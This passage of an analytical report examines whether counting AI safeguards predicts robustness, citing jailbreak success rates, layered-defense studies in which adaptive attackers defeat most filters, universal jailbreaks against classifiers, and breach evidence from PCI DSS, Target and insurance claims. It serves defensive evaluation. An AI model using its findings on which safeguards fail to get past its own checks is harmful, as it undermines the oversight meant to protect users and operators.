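Fable 5.1 then reversed the improvement. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, it did worse than both its predecessor and the older Opus 4.8. The largest change was in the attack that requires the least effort, a single rewritten attempt, where the success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. This shows that a good score may not hold after a minor update. It doesn't show that a static benchmark misranked a model, because Franco didn't run the static attacks on Fable 5.1. Some results improved in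 the same release. For example, adaptive search succeeded about half as often on requests that endanger children. Timm and colleagues found similarly mixed results when Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3. The expert's ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats stopped working, while defenses in the other domains stayed about as weak or got weaker.

Part of the reversal may come from Franco's use of a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. The choice of attacker can matter a lot. Jain and colleagues found that pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Franco reasonably argues that a better attacker would not explain why one category got much safer, but considers only the direction of the change reliable, not its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show whether the attacker contributed to the reversal.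 Opus 4.8's rank also depends on how many of the judges' verdicts must be harmful. If one out of five is enough, Opus 4.8 is slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

The bottom half of the table shows that a high refusal rate is not the same as robustness. Fable 5 gave no reply to nearly half of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. When the models did reply, the adaptive search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from not replying. But on the rewritten attempts, Fable 5 remained much stronger than Opus 4.8 even when it replied.

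Franco's distinction is useful, but a buyer should still count silence as protection. An attack fails whether the model stays silent or answers safely, so the rate over all attempts is the right measure of protection against this attacker. The rate among replies matters against an attacker who can make the model engage. It also matters for interpreting benchmarks, because a high score earned by refusing anything suspicious is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it engages.

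### Why success rates from different tests may not be comparable

Published attack success rates for the same model can differ widely. For GPT-5.4, 0DIN's *LLM rankings* gives a rate of 36%, from 1,385 fixed attacks that outside researchers had validated. Conley and Chang measured 2.7% with fixed prompts and 24.7% with adaptive conversations. 0DIN's static test therefore makes the model look worse than Conley and Chang's adaptive test does. Both results could be correct, because a collection of proven attacks should succeed more often than a broad set of prompts.

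Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same kind of quantity and each test measures it accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients are alive after two years on a new drug than after three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, however large the trial. Similarly, they say an attack success rate depends on what counts as success, which requests attackers make, what they know, and what resources they can use. If two tests differ in any of these, their rates may measure different things.

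Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show how easily this happens. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either, while Franco's adaptive search succeeded on 5.02% of requests for one and 8.52% for the other. These results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for a single attack that works on three quarters of the requests in a dangerous domain, while Franco's attacker made a new attack for each request. Franco's requests also covered misinformation, harassment and copyright. For the company with the email assistant, the theft of one customer's file would be enough, so the success rate per request is closer to its problem, although Franco tested jailbreaks and not prompt injection.

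Judge errors can violate the second condition. If 10% of a system's responses give harmful help, the MLCommons judge would report 42%, based on its error rates on its labeled set. In FAR.AI's own check, its judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attempts, so it would report 10%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found even larger differences in an experiment with eight attacks, three small open-weight models and 50 requests. One attack ranked first of the eight, with a 96.0% success rate, under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases. It ranked last, at 2.7%, under an AI model that also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. The researchers read the responses from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request.

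The ranking of the models was much more stable than the ranking of the attacks. The rates below are each model's average over the eight attacks, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| AI model with scoring rules | 10% | 23% | 47% |

Llama 2 ranks first and Vicuna last under all three judges, even though Llama 2's rate varies more than fourfold between them. This is some evidence, though from only three old models, that a ranking can hold up even with a bad judge, as long as the same judge scores every model. It does not justify comparing a model in the top row with one in the bottom row, which would make Vicuna appear about as safe as Llama 2.

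The number of attempts matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests once, without any jailbreak, and none of the judges counted a success. When they asked each request 100 times in the same words, the AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of those may be false alarms, since the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

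Giving every model the same test avoids most of these problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and tests their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, using test items that the company keeps private. Among three models released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was the hardest to break (1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological ones succeeded), followed by GPT-6.2 Sol (2.3% and 3.3%) and Gemini 4 Neon (5.7% and 6.2%). The order is the same for both hazards, but with three models that would happen by chance one time in six. Comparing the tracker with another tester's ranking would require many more models that appear in both. In Gray Swan's public contest that ended on November 27, success rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts across 24 models. Contestants chose their own attacks, so a model with a 3% rate in the contest and one with a 3% rate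 on the tracker's chemical test may not be equally hard to break.

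## Does having more kinds of safeguard make a system harder to break?

Adding a safeguard makes a system harder to break only if it stops attacks that the existing safeguards let through. Control coverage, such as the vendor's filters for 19 of 20 categories, can't show whether it does, so anyone who scores a system by counting its safeguards is assuming that each one adds protection.

### When misses multiply

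The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose an attack must get past three filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the attacks, or 0.1%. If they fail on the same inputs, together they miss 10%, the same as one filter. An attacker with 200 independent attempts would have an 18% chance of getting through at least once in the first case and would almost certainly get through in the second. A checklist would show three filters in both cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who recommend layers rarely estimate how much protection each one adds.

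The correlation between two filters' failures measures how much more often they fail together than chance would predict. It is 0 if one filter's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same attacks. It is negative if each filter tends to catch what the other misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship for two safeguards that face the same inputs, where *p₁* and *p₂* are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation:

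share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their misses. That share is 1% with no correlation, 3.7% with a correlation of 0.3, and 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

Failures can correlate even between systems built independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in code from 12 AI models. Combining five models by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain that independent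 failures would have allowed.

### AI judges and a list of rules

Safeguards of different kinds may overlap less than safeguards of the same kind. In *Evaluate the Stack*, Yang (2026) tested gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One gate was a list of 174 fixed rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges. The table shows results for two of the gate pairs on 560 actions that the gates should have blocked.

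| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule list and AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught about half of what the first one missed. The rule list caught nearly nine tenths, even though it was the weaker safeguard on its own. This is some support for counting kinds of safeguard rather than counting filters that all work the same way.

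A different kind of gate still has to be good at the task. The rule list missed 52.9% of the actions it should have blocked in a separate set involving cloud systems, which the rules weren't written for. Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which lowered the list's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower miss rate even though the new rules added nothing to a stack with three judges.

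These tests used a fixed set of actions, and no attacker adapted to the gates. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The near-zero correlation between the rules and the judges was measured only on those 560 actions, and an attacker could look for cases that both miss.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, from August 2026, includes attackers who know which safeguard they face. The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model that is fairly easy to jailbreak:

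- A likelihood filter blocks text that the model finds improbable, and a token-anomaly filter looks for unusual surface patterns.
- A guard model, which is a separate AI model, classifies both the request and the answer.
- Two probes read Vicuna's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer.
- A refusal-priming prompt is a standing instruction that makes the model readier to refuse.
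- A perturbation aggregator runs several slightly altered copies of each input and follows the majority of the answers.

The main attacker, which the researchers call fluent, is an automated search that tried a median of 720 candidates for each of 100 harmful requests. It ran three times against each safeguard, starting from the inputs it had found against the undefended model. A second attacker, itself a language model, tried a median of 24 candidates per request. The researchers also sent the plain requests and one attack that they reused unchanged. The table gives the ASR for each.

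| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed attack | Fluent attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% |
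| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

With no safeguard, the fluent attacker succeeded 74% of the time, with a 95% interval of 69% to 79%. All seven safeguards would count equally on a checklist, but five of them left the attacker's success rate inside that interval. The aggregator lowered the rate modestly, and only the guard model made a large difference.

Testing each safeguard against the fixed attack would not have revealed this. The refusal-priming prompt cut that attack's success rate from 32% to 13%, but the fluent attacker succeeded 75% of the time against the same prompt. The likelihood filter and the guard model both stopped the fixed attack completely, but the filter barely affected the fluent attacker.

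The second attacker succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the fluent attacker, despite having about a thirtieth of the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of its attempts failed against the guard, but about 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The refusal-priming prompt, which had been useless against the fluent attacker, was the strongest of the seven against the second.

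Real attackers can try more than one method. According to the published counts, an attacker using both attacks would have succeeded in 76% of cases against the undefended model, 76% against the refusal-priming prompt and 21% against the guard model. The guard still helps, but testing with only the fluent attacker would have made it look about seven times as strong as it is against someone using both.

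The study is less clear about whether the safeguards share weaknesses. When the fluent attacker attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations between the six weaker safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs against the undefended model had an average correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. A designer therefore can't use these correlations to choose which of the safeguards to combine.

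A high correlation between two safeguards' failures can also mean that neither safeguard blocks anything. The researchers ran every safeguard on 800 inputs from their attacks. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with those of a system with no safeguard.

### What stacking them achieved

The researchers attacked the whole stack to measure how much protection the layers gave together. They also sent it 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and counted how many it refused.

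| Safeguards in place | ASR, fluent attacker | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The six others together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The stack of six safeguards let through about 19 times as many attacks as the guard model alone and refused three times as many harmless requests, so a buyer who chose by counting safeguards would pick the worse system. Adding those six to the guard model didn't measurably change the share of attacks that succeeded, since the study can't distinguish 2% from 3%. It did make the system nearly unusable, and the full stack answered only two of the 400 harmless requests in another set.

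The best of the six weaker safeguards left an attack success rate of 65% on its own, and adding the other five lowered it by about seven percentage points. Multiplying the six individual success rates gives a much lower figure, 14%, partly because this counts the model's own refusals six times. A more careful estimate is the share of requests on which the attacker beat every safeguard separately. That share is 47%, still lower than the 57% that the attacker achieved against all six together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, which tests of one safeguard at a time can't detect. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

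The results on a second model, Llama 2 7B, were similar where the researchers could measure them. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the stack of six and 5% of the time against the refusal-priming prompt alone. The full stack withstood all 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request. Llama 2 already refused half of those requests without any added safeguards.

Both models are small and old, and the study covers single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injection. The judge that scored the answers was unreliable on borderline cases. When one researcher relabeled several hundred responses, mostly difficult ones, the success rates rose by up to six percentage points. That is too little to affect the gap between the guard model and the rest, but the smaller differences among the other six could change.

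Layers have also proved weak against a tailored attack outside these two models. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a layered pipeline held a strong existing attack to a 0% success rate, but a tailored attack succeeded in 71% of cases.

### How often has anyone tested the safeguard against the attack?

Checklists often count a safeguard as stopping an attack that nobody has tested it against. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, collected 284 attacks and 452 safeguards from 98 sources. It then listed every pair of safeguard and attack that a source explicitly linked, 660 in total.

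| Evidence for the pair | Pairs | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|
| No test against that attack | 382 | 58% |
| Tested, limited protection | 139 | 21% |
| Tested, partial protection | 107 | 16% |
| Tested, strong protection | 32 | 5% |

To be rated "strong" against an attack, a safeguard had to address the attack's core mechanism and let the attack succeed only rarely under the test conditions. Those conditions did not have to include an adaptive attacker, so even some of the 32 safeguard-attack pairs rated strong may not withstand one.

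The survey describes published research, so the 5% doesn't estimate how many safeguards work in commercial products. Research papers propose many defenses that no vendor uses, and vendors may run tests they don't publish. The ratings also require judgment. Before the researchers resolved their differences, two people coding the same safeguards agreed on the type of control 69% of the time, and on what the safeguard directly protects only 41% of the time. Even with these limits, the 382 untested pairs are a problem for any checklist built from this literature, because a team could tick every box without any test results.

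The buyer could ask the vendor for the missing evidence on each pair of safeguard and attack. For the email assistant, one pair would be the incoming-mail filter and a planted instruction to send out a customer's file. A useful answer would give the attack's success rate with and without the filter, for a stated attacker and number of attempts.

### The case for layers

Layering safeguards is still sensible, since no available safeguard is reliable enough alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares AI safety with nuclear safety, which depends on surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable plants. A second safeguard helps whenever it stops anything the first one misses, even if their failures are strongly correlated. In Yang's tests, adding a second AI judge still halved the misses.

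Safeguards that act at different points can also complement each other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data with Circuit Breakers, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. The combination withstood some attacks better than data filtering alone. Containment can also help by limiting the damage after an attack gets through. If the buyer's assistant has no permission to send customer files outside the company, it can't send one even when an attacker has gotten past every filter. Only 48 of the 452 safeguards in Truong-Le and colleagues' survey are containment measures, while 388 are meant to prevent or detect attacks.

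The most detailed evidence that well-built safeguards make a system harder to break comes from tests of Anthropic's classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack four versions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

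| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last version, which Anthropic designed for production use. They found one flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no method got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. An attacker who needs tens of hours of skilled work to find one flaw faces a real obstacle. The trend across versions is less certain because the counts are small. If the last version had been no better than the first, testers would still have found one flaw or none about 12% of the time.

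The second version replaced two classifiers with one, which reads the answer together with the request. A checklist would count this change as the loss of one safeguard, but the flaw rate was about half as high, so the number of classifiers doesn't explain the improvement. The new design may not explain all of it either, because the second version also used more computing power and protected a different model.

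Counting the two-stage system as two safeguards is also misleading. The first stage screens everything using little compute, and the second checks only what the first flags, so an attack needs to get past only one of them. If each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, the system would miss 19%, whereas two filters that could each block any attack would together miss 1%. Anthropic reduces this risk by making the first stage flag very readily. In the production version, the first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

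Combining a probe with a classifier seemed to add protection. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. The test was static, and Cunningham and colleagues used the same data to choose how to weight the two scores, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. The finding agrees with Yang's result that pairing a safeguard with one of a different kind works better than pairing it with another of the same kind.

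Even thousands of hours of testing show only whether the people who took part could break a system. No participant in the official program found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in enough detail. But experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Other tests also show that some systems have become harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but the expert time needed to find them has increased for some models and types of request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also differ widely between developers. None of these comparisons isolates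 the effect of the number of layers, since better training or better filters could also have produced these results.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that no single safeguard on Claude Fable 5 is perfect but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a narrower bypass within days, though it gave access only to abilities that weaker models also had. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% applies to a known technique, so it doesn't show how much harder the next bypass will be to find.

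Hours of expert work are also a poor measure of how hard a system is to break once attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

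## Did security compliance and security ratings predict breaches?

Companies have used security checklists and scores for decades, so network security has records of which scored organizations attackers later broke into. AI safety mostly lacks such records. In the network security records, certificates and simple counts of security tools did not reliably predict breaches. Signs of how well an organization maintained its systems were better predictors, but mainly of incidents that don't depend on an attacker targeting a particular victim.

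### What an audit certifies and what a rating measures

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of rules that card companies impose on merchants. Its 12 broad requirements break down into more than 200 detailed ones. For example, a merchant must change default accounts, require two-factor authentication for remote access to the payment network, and monitor critical files for changes. Every year, a large merchant hires an accredited assessor, who reads documents, interviews staff and examines a sample of systems.

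A merchant passes the assessment only if it meets every applicable requirement, so on paper its control coverage is 100%. But the certificate covers only the part of the network that handles card data, and only at the time of the assessment. The assessment also doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to get in.

Companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard rate an organization's security using what anyone can observe over the internet, so the organization doesn't have to cooperate. Their exact formulas are proprietary, but Liu, Sarabi and colleagues describe a similar method in full in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They used public registration records to work out which internet addresses belong to each organization. They checked those addresses for five kinds of misconfiguration, such as invalid website certificates, and for appearances on 11 blacklists of machines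 that send spam, host phishing pages or scan other networks. From this they derived 258 features for each organization, including how long bad activity lasted. A program that combines many decision trees turned the features into a risk score between 0 and 1.

### Target and the Office of Personnel Management

Target, one of the largest US retailers, passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. About two months later, attackers entered its network and stole data from about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

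The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers stole a password from a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They then reached the cash registers, by a route that was still unclear when the report was written, and installed software that copied card data from the registers' memory. Target's security team did not react when the intrusion detection system raised urgent alerts about the installation of tools for moving the data out, or when antivirus software flagged the same server.

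Target's finance chief told Congress that the company had firewalls, malware detection, intrusion detection and tools to prevent data loss. Target would have passed a checklist for all four. The detection tools did work, but people mishandled the alerts. The attackers entered through a different part of the network from the one certified, so the certificate may also have been accurate within its scope. According to Target's annual report, quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-531*, an assessor found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" to be compliant.

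The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's personnel files, had poor security audits before it was breached. Federal law requires yearly security audits of each agency, and OPM's inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses since 2007. The November 2014 audit found that 11 of the 21 computer systems due for a security authorization that year were running without a valid one. None of the agency's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a smart card. In 2015, OPM disclosed that attackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The attackers took those records before the 2014 audit came out, so only the earlier audits could have predicted the theft.

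Target had passed its assessment and OPM had done badly in its audits, and both lost millions of records. Neither case is much evidence about whether audits predict breaches, since both are famous only because they were breached. If 90% of large retailers held a certificate and certificates made no difference, about 90% of breached retailers would still have been certified. Testing whether audits predict breaches also requires knowing how many organizations with good and bad audits were never breached.

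### Could the card industry's reply ever be wrong?

After the Target breach, congressional committees scheduled hearings with two officials of the council that oversees PCI DSS (eWeek, *PCI Set to Testify on Security Standards*, 2014). When a company that passed its assessment is breached, the card industry usually replies that the company had since fallen out of compliance. Verizon, which both assesses merchants and investigates breaches, wrote in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when they were breached. Target said in its annual report that it expected the card networks' investigator to claim that it, too, had not been compliant at the time of its breach.

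The reply may well be true, but it would probably be true even if the standard did nothing to prevent breaches. Suppose a company has a 99% chance of meeting each of 200 requirements on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 200 is about 13%, so an investigator who visited such companies at random would find a lapse at about 87% of them, whether or not they had been breached.

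After a breach, investigators also know where to look for lapses. In Target's case, the Senate staff cite the rule on default accounts, which Target may have broken if one theory of the attack is right, and the rule on monitoring critical files. An attack that goes unnoticed for weeks nearly always suggests that some monitoring rule was not met. If any successful attack is taken as proof of a lapse, no breach could be evidence against the standard.

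For a fair test, investigators could assess 50 breached companies and 50 similar ones with no known breach, without being told which were which. If 13% of the unbreached companies were fully compliant and none of the breached ones were, that would be good evidence for the standard. If compliance made no difference, about 13% of the breached companies should be compliant too, and the chance of finding none among 50 would be less than one in a thousand.

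Even a favorable result would be of limited use to someone reading a certificate. It would show that continuous compliance protects a company, but a certificate records only one past assessment. A customer deciding whether to trust Target in October 2013 could see only the certificate, and so could not tell whether Target was still compliant.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

Liu and colleagues tested their ratings on more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. They trained the program on earlier incidents and tested it on predicting later ones. At one setting, it flagged 90% of the organizations that later had an incident and 10% of those that had none on record. It predicted incidents up to a year ahead about as well as those within a month.

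How useful that is depends on how rare incidents are. Suppose 1% of 100,000 organizations will have one:

| | Later incident | No incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 100 | 89,100 | 0.1% |

A flagged organization is more than 70 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one, which helps insurers set prices. But a buyer who rejected every flagged supplier would turn away 11 that would not have had an incident for every one that would.

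The program may also have done well partly because the victims tended to have larger networks than the organizations it compared them with. The organizations without incidents were a random sample from 2.6 million registered network owners, many of which are probably small and unlikely to make the news. Some of the victims were very large networks. For example, when someone defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers had to count the whole network of the city's hosting company as the victim. Separating large, busy networks from small, quiet ones is easier than telling which of two similar companies is more secure. Size was one of the program's inputs and accounted for about a tenth of its predictions, but other inputs may have reflected size too.

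With a cutoff of 0.85, Liu and colleagues' program would have caught four of the five biggest breaches of 2014 on their list and missed Target, which scored 0.84. About 10% of organizations without a known incident scored above the cutoff, so Target was close to the riskiest tenth, and its score was more of a warning than its certificate. But the researchers calculated that score after the breach. Home Depot was caught with a score of exactly 0.85, so a slightly different cutoff would have changed the count.

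The frequency and duration of flare-ups in malicious activity contributed about twice as much to the forecast as the amount of activity. A company that cleans up infected machines quickly probably does other maintenance promptly too. The misconfigurations were the weakest predictor alone, but they added a lot when combined with the other signs. US government agencies partly funded the study, and two of the researchers also worked for QuadMetrics, which sells security ratings.

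### More security tools and more breaches

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) offers the closest parallel to control coverage. The study tracked as many as 5,882 US hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 breaches. The researchers counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, and expected hospitals with more of them to have fewer breaches.

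In 2005, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach, and the relationship did not improve over the following years.

Angst and colleagues blame symbolic adoption, in which an organization adopts a practice for appearances without making it part of its work. They compare it to a house with an alarm sticker but no alarm. In substantive adoption, staff use and maintain the technology. The statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups, labeled symbolic and substantive. The link between more technologies and more breaches grew each year in the symbolic group, by about 6% in odds per technology, but did not grow significantly in the substantive group. Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be smaller, older and for-profit.

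The explanation is plausible, and Target's ignored alerts fit it. But nobody visited the hospitals to see how they used their technology. The model formed the groups from the hospitals' breach histories, so using the groups to explain breaches is partly circular. The symbolic group also seems small. By 2013, its modeled breach probability was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model fits that year's data, at most about 6% of hospitals can belong to the symbolic group.

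The researchers also counted each breach at a health system once for every hospital in the system. They found 515 breaches for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study that did not count this way found 234 hospitals with at least one breach. If large health systems also buy more security technology, this counting method alone could make technology and breaches appear correlated.

### How a useful control can look harmful

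Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, a review that the European Commission funded, show that simple statistics often make security spending, or even installing updates, look harmful. The organizations that attackers most want to break into also tend to spend the most on security. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A control halves the risk for banks and for shops, but most of the organizations that have it are banks:

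| | Breached, with the control | Breached, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 banks | 64 of 800 (8%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| 1,000 shops | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All together | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the control makes breaches more likely. Woods and Böhme find that measures of security help explain who gets compromised once a study accounts for how much attackers want a target and how exposed it is. This is especially true when the study combines several measures.

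Timing can produce the same illusion, because companies often buy security after an attack. Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), using a mandatory government survey of Israeli companies. They studied 993 companies that knew of a security directive issued in 2017. Each company reported which of 20 security controls it had and whether it had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past year.

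In a simple comparison, companies with more controls again had more incidents. The researchers then used the directive to separate cause from effect. Companies that said they had fully implemented it averaged 15.8 controls, and 42% of them had handled an attack. The others averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had handled an attack. If the directive affected incidents only by leading companies to adopt more of these controls, the extra 1.1 controls account for the seven-point difference, or about six points per control. After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, the researchers estimate that going from 13 controls to 18 lowers the chance of an incident from 81% to 58% for large companies that use cloud services, and that adopting all six of the most basic controls lowers it from 80% to 42% for the companies most at risk.

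This is the best evidence that a count of controls can predict something, but it assumes that the calculation isolates the effect of the controls. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a company is vigilant. A vigilant company may also install updates faster and read its alerts, and the calculation would attribute the effect of those habits to the number of controls. The outcome also includes failed attempts that a security team had to deal with, not just breaches, and only about 10% of the companies that handled an incident reported any harm. Companies reported both their controls and their incidents themselves, so one that never noticed an attack would have answered "no".

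The studies of hospitals and Israeli companies therefore don't clearly contradict each other. Gandal and colleagues cite another hospital study, which found that hospitals that invested in security before their first breach were less likely to have a later one. But Angst and colleagues compared technology in one year with breaches in other years to test whether timing explained their result, and the result barely changed.

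### What insurance claims show

An insurance claim is a better outcome measure than a news report, because it usually means somebody lost money. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of security controls and real incidents, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Many of the industry studies use claims.

The insurance broker Marsh and BitSight compared security ratings with insurance claims from November 2018 to June 2021. BitSight's overall rating was the strongest predictor of claims they tested, followed by how quickly a company installs security updates. In a similar analysis by Marsh and SecurityScorecard, the speed of installing updates again came second, behind a combined measure of the security of devices and software. These results are encouraging for ratings, but the strongest predictor tested could still be a weak one. The rating companies also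 helped to produce the results, and they are unlikely to publish a study that finds their product useless.

In 2023, Marsh compared claims with companies' answers to questionnaires about 11 controls. For six of these controls, the table shows how many times less likely a claim was for companies that had the control.

| Control | Reduction in the likelihood of a claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unneeded functions) | 5.58 times |
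| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 times |
| Monitoring laptops and other devices | 2.23 times |
| Security training | 1.76 times |
| Email filtering | 1.56 times |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 times |

A checklist that gives each control one point would weight hardening and multi-factor authentication equally. But Marsh tested each control separately, without adjusting for the others or for the type of company. Companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well, and those other practices may account for some of the 5.58.

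In another study in the review, companies with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for companies without it. A second login step doesn't help restore files after an attack. Companies that used one were probably better prepared in general, so the comparison is a misleading measure of the login step's own effect.

Multi-factor authentication came last on Marsh's list, even though a Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Both results could be correct, because a company that requires it for 95% of its accounts can truthfully report using it, and an attacker can look for the other 5%. The review also suggests that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. It concludes that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control.

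Poor maintenance was also associated with more claims in insurers' own data. The insurer Coalition found that customers using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim, and those with a single unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file one.

Evidence about certificates is much scarcer. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian power-grid operators that found mixed effects from the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, a University of Oxford report, says there is no scientific or verifiable way to measure the real value of complying with such standards.

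Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies basic controls such as firewalls and prompt updates, and companies need it to win some government contracts. The UK government advertises that organizations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so this figure doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the controls rather than to the companies' own care.

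An earlier estimate for the scheme was even more favorable. Researchers checked 200 randomly chosen known software vulnerabilities against four imaginary companies. Of the 137 that could have affected the companies, the scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with all but two (98.5%). The review gives two reasons not to read this as 98.5% protection. The researchers assumed that companies install updates promptly, which many don't. They also chose vulnerabilities at random, while real attackers pick the most useful ones and exploit only about 5% of those known. Treating a result from a random sample as protection against those attackers is the same mistake as treating an average pass rate as robustness against an attacker who chooses the category.

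### Size and silence

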